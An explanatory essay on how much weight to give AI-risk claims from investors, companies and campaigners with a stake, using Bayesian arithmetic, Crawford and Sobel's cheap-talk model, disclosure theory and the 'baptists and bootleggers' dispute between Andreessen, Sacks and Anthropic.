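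Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a bad origin rarely proves a claim false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. If a man formed a belief by consulting one, or by wishful thinking, his believing it is no evidence that it is true or that it is false. It would be evidence that the belief is false only if his method were "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones.

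Klement also describes a legitimate use of such reasoning. People sometimes argue that a claim must be true because well-informed people believe it. This assumes that the claim's truth best explains their belief, and a critic can fairly offer another explanation, such as wishful thinking. Mentioning Casado's investments is therefore a fair reply to "the people who fund this technology aren't worried", but it doesn't address his argument that existing computer-security rules already apply to AI.

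Many statements combine reasoning that listeners can check themselves with facts they must take on trust. Huang's point that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them is simple arithmetic, but his listeners had to trust his figure of "millions" of Huawei chips. His stake in Nvidia is a reason to check that figure, but it is no reason to reject the arithmetic.

### One denial, starting from even odds

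The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford measure an argument's strength by how much it should change someone's degree of belief, and the same method works for testimony.

Suppose that a listener thinks a risk is equally likely to be real or unreal. A neutral expert, who always either denies the risk or confirms it, denies it 80% of the time when it is unreal and 20% of the time when it is real. After the expert's denial, the probability that the risk is unreal is

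(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 80%

An investor with a stake denies the risk 95% of the time when it is unreal and 85% of the time when it is real. The same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 53%

| Speaker | Denies an unreal risk | Denies a real risk | Chance the risk is unreal after a denial | Chance the risk is real after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
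| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Investor | 95% | 85% | 53% | 75% |

The expert is four times as likely to deny the risk when it isn't real as when it is, but the investor is only 1.12 times as likely. The investor's denial is weak evidence because the investor would deny the risk in almost any circumstances. An admission from the investor is much stronger evidence, because the investor makes one 15% of the time when the risk is real and only 5% of the time when it isn't. It counts for nearly as much as an admission from the expert, although the listener will hear one from the investor only 10% of the time.

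These percentages are invented, but the reviews of passive smoking give a rough idea of real ones. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco ties, 94% wrongly found no harm, compared with 13% of the others. Even if authors with ties would always have found no harm when there was none, their finding should have raised an undecided reader's confidence that passive smoking is harmless only from 50% to 52%. On the same generous assumption, the same finding by other authors could have raised it to 88%.

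How much an investor's denial of AI risk should count doesn't depend on the motive behind it. A sincere doubter who went into AI because it seemed safe will deny the risk whether or not it is real, and so will a cynic protecting a fund. A listener can therefore discount the denial without accusing either of lying.

An interested party's denial may deserve less weight, but it is evidence that the risk is real only if that party is more likely to deny real risks than unreal ones. A company might behave that way if it denied a danger only after its own staff had found it. If the investor's two percentages were swapped, a denial would lower the chance that the risk is unreal to 47%. Critics who think every industry denial proves there is something to hide are assuming this pattern, and nobody has shown that AI investors follow it.

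The investor's denial should also have little effect on people who already have an opinion. Someone who put the chance that the risk is real at 10% should lower it to 9%, and someone at 90% should lower it to 89%.

### Twenty-five signatures

If several people judge a risk independently, their ratios multiply. Twenty-five investors who each deny it would together have a ratio of about 16, since 1.12 is a rounded figure for 0.95/0.85 and

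(0.95 / 0.85)²⁵ ≈ 16

That would raise the chance that the risk is not real to 94%. Two neutral experts who had worked separately would have the same effect, because each would multiply the odds by 4, and 4 × 4 is 16.

But investors with the same stake are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, all 25 deny the risk whenever one does, so the other 24 denials add no evidence and the probability stays at 53%. If the 25 fall into five independent groups, it rises to 64%. Klement likewise argues that when wishful thinking or pressure to conform can explain why many people agree, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

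Another weakness of open letters is that readers see who signed but not who refused. An organiser who can approach several hundred companies will probably find 25 that agree, whether or not the claim is true. Some people also sign without checking, as Carmack did with the letter to President Biden, and their signatures add little to the writer's word.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

An adviser can usually say more than yes or no. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much detail a decision-maker can believe when the adviser knows more but wants something slightly different.

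Let t be how lightly a government ought to regulate AI, from 0 (very strictly) to 1 (not at all), with every value equally likely. The adviser knows t. The decision-maker doesn't, and chooses a level of regulation y after hearing the adviser. Each wants to keep a loss as small as possible:

decision-maker's loss = (y − t)²

adviser's loss = (y − t − b)²

The number b is the adviser's bias. If b is 0.1, the adviser always wants regulation to be slightly lighter than it should be. The adviser and the decision-maker agree that a more dangerous technology needs stricter rules, and disagree only about how strict the rules should be.

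In a 2025 class recorded by MIT OpenCourseWare, a lecturer shows why complete honesty breaks down. If the decision-maker believed every number, an adviser who knew that t was 0.5 would say 0.6. If the decision-maker subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, an adviser who expected the correction would say 0.7. The decision-maker therefore can't learn anything from exact numbers.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose that the adviser says only whether t is below or above some threshold c. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "below" and (1 + c)/2 after "above". An adviser who finds t exactly at the threshold has to be equally happy with either decision, so the adviser's ideal, c + b, must lie halfway between them:

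c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and the decision is 0.15 if the adviser says "below" and 0.65 if the adviser says "above". An adviser who knows that t is 0.2 would like 0.3. A decision of 0.65 is too light even for this adviser, who does better to say "below" and accept 0.15.

The adviser can't credibly give more detail than a two-way message. With a bias b of 0.1, each range has to be 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one below it, so three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, and the whole scale is only 1 long. If the bias is 0.25 or more, even a two-way message isn't credible, and the decision-maker should ignore the adviser. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that advice can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

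In this example, "AI needs strict rules" narrows t to 30% of the scale, while "light rules are enough" leaves 70% of it open. The message that goes against the adviser's leaning is therefore more precise. Overall, the advice still reduces the decision-maker's average squared error by 63%, from about 0.083 to 0.031. A legislator who refused to hear from industry would lose a lot of information if the industry's bias was small, but would lose very little by ignoring an investor who opposes almost any rule.

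### When a speaker can offer proof

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can say anything without penalty but cannot prove any of it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a model that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

Interested parties are much more informative when they can prove what they say. Suppose ten AI companies can each prove their score on a safety test. The company with the best score publishes it. People then assume that the other nine did worse, so the best of those nine also gains by publishing. The same reasoning applies to each remaining company except the worst, which has no reason to publish. The public therefore learns every score, even though all ten companies are biased in their own favour.

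This works only if people know the companies have scores to hide. A company that stays silent may not have run the test. A law requiring every developer to run the test would remove that excuse, even if publication remained voluntary.

A specialist could check and refute a16z's false claim to lawmakers about interpretability without knowing what the firm had invested in. Most of Ramaswamy's claims about SB 1047 were also checkable. Nobody can check a forecast that AI will remain harmless for twenty years, so a listener with no other evidence has to rely on the forecaster's judgement. The forecaster's stake matters most in such cases.

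### Baptists and bootleggers

Investors make the same accusation against people who warn about AI. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, compared the debate to Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers grew rich because they could sell liquor without legal competition. In the AI debate, he wrote, the Baptists sincerely fear a disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source rivals.

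He argued that the bootleggers tend to win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but it left the same banks larger than before. His colleague McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, added that more than a thousand small banks had closed since the law passed. Those closures are weak evidence against Dodd-Frank, because small American banks had already been disappearing for decades.

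The economist Bruce Yandle devised the comparison with Prohibition, extending George Stigler's theory that small, organised groups tend to get the regulation they want. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that such alliances need not be cynical. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a legal version of the argument, in which technology companies that call for regulation help to write it and "convert public fears into private moats". It adds that not all regulation is futile or harmful.

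Andreessen wrote that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". His theory about who profits from a law therefore cannot show that the danger is imaginary. He accepted this, writing that it wasn't enough to identify the people involved and "impugn their motives".

A few paragraphs later he questioned their motives anyway. He suggested that some AI developers talk about danger to make their work sound important, and he compared the safety movement to Californian cults. He also wrote that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". That is reasonable advice about anyone's testimony, including that of a venture capitalist whose funds gain when people are optimistic about AI. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of its links about people paid to attack AI. He found a Stanford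 project that had reported many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern.

### Whether alarm is profitable

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, in response to an essay in which its co-founder Jack Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

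In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied a week later that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with yearly revenue below $500 million. He also wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them made no sense.

Readers can check his claim about the exemption against the public record. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed its requirement for independent audits, both in response to opponents. The bill therefore seems poorly suited to keeping out small rivals. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill openly, and that OpenAI had reportedly tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats.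 If developers of closed models generally expected to profit from such laws, OpenAI would likely have welcomed this one.

The exemption doesn't fully clear Anthropic. Amodei told KQED that the company did not want "to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", so he was also thinking of its reputation. A successful startup would eventually reach $500 million in revenue and lose the exemption, and a mild law could lead to a stricter one. In August 2026 Sacks warned against a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval.

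Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. He conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and losing a competitor matters more in an industry that has few.

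In the same dispute, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were hurting AI companies' business. If that is true, the warnings cost Anthropic money too, because it needs new data centres and willing customers. Sacks's theory would then hold only if Anthropic gained more from handicapping its rivals than it lost from public hostility, and neither man estimated either amount. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the hostility. He called the problem a "crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

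Warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise it, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported this accusation from the chief executive of OpenAI, whose models compete with Anthropic's. His stake is a reason to give the accusation less weight, but not to dismiss it. The better answer is that Anthropic had reported specific flaws in other people's software, whose programmers could check whether the flaws existed.

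Developers of closed models don't always call for more rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies that cite rivalry with China when they offer voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from regulation.

### Who pays the people who warn

McCune wrote that much of the pressure for regulation comes from advocacy groups whose funders, including "legacy corporations", benefit from less competition. He didn't name the groups or the funders, so the charge is hard to check. Lonsdale's criticism was more specific. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), he objected to people close to Anthropic and OpenAI paying outside groups to campaign for stricter rules. Filings and reports on the 2026 elections show that Anthropic has given a lot of money to a group that campaigns for such rules.

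Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy have responded to the suggestion that safety research is a scheme to collect money. They say that if every safety researcher lost their job because the problem turned out to be easy, humanity would be better off than if nobody had looked into it. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge, because researchers who depend on grants could still lose income from a finding that benefits humanity.

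A better answer is that many safety researchers could probably have earned more building AI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the interviewer, Ben Thompson, observed that people who understand technology can likewise earn more at a technology company than as journalists. Money is therefore an unlikely reason for these researchers to have entered the field, although it may affect what they say once their salaries depend on it.

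The arithmetic for denials works in reverse for warnings. Suppose that a campaigner whose job depends on public concern warns of a risk 95% of the time when it is real and 85% of the time when it isn't. A warning raises the chance that the risk is real from 50% to 53%, while a reassurance lowers it from 50% to 25%. If the campaigner warns and an investor denies, the two statements cancel out, leaving the listener at 50%. If a neutral expert then gave an opinion, the listener would consider it 80% likely to be right.

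Anthropic's bias is harder to judge than the campaigner's because the company both sells AI and warns about it. Public alarm about AI might hurt its rivals, but it might also frighten its customers. If these incentives partly cancel out, Anthropic's net bias is smaller than that of a firm with only one of them, and Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that its advice could be more informative. However, their model assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the bias, and outsiders don't know either of these for Anthropic.

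### What disclosure can repair

A listener who mistakes the investor for a neutral expert will be 80% sure that the risk is unreal, when they should be only 53% sure. Disclosure prevents this mistake, so it mattered that some of the academics who called for more evidence had not listed their company ties, whatever the merits of their article.

A useful disclosure says what the stake is and appears where readers will see it. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* opens with "This is a column about AI. My fiancé works at Anthropic," so readers know immediately which way the columnist might lean. McCune's essay ends with a long notice that the views are those of individual staff, that a16z is a registered investment adviser, and that nothing in the post is an offer to sell securities. The notice may meet legal requirements, but it leaves out what the rules he opposes would cost the firm.

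Andreessen told Stratechery that his firm is regulated and that he tries not to mention specific companies. Leaving out company names protects listeners from hidden advertisements for those companies, but not from a bias in favour of the whole industry. He also said that he sometimes goes quiet in public because people who invest in companies have responsibilities, so what he says has to be "palatable for the people who rely on me". Listeners can infer that they don't hear all his opinions, which they would not have learned from a standard notice.

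Knowing that a speaker is biased does not reveal what the speaker left out. The decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model knows exactly how biased the adviser is, but still learns only whether t is above or below 0.3. Disclosure also cannot make 25 signers with the same stake independent of one another, or produce a neutral expert in a field where most experts work for the industry. It can do harm if readers treat the stake as a refutation and ignore the argument.

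Speakers can help their listeners more by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds. Andreessen asked people who fear AI to do this: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" These are good questions for investors too. An investor who thinks AI adds nothing to the danger of biological weapons could name a test result that would prove otherwise, and let someone with no shares in the company run the test.
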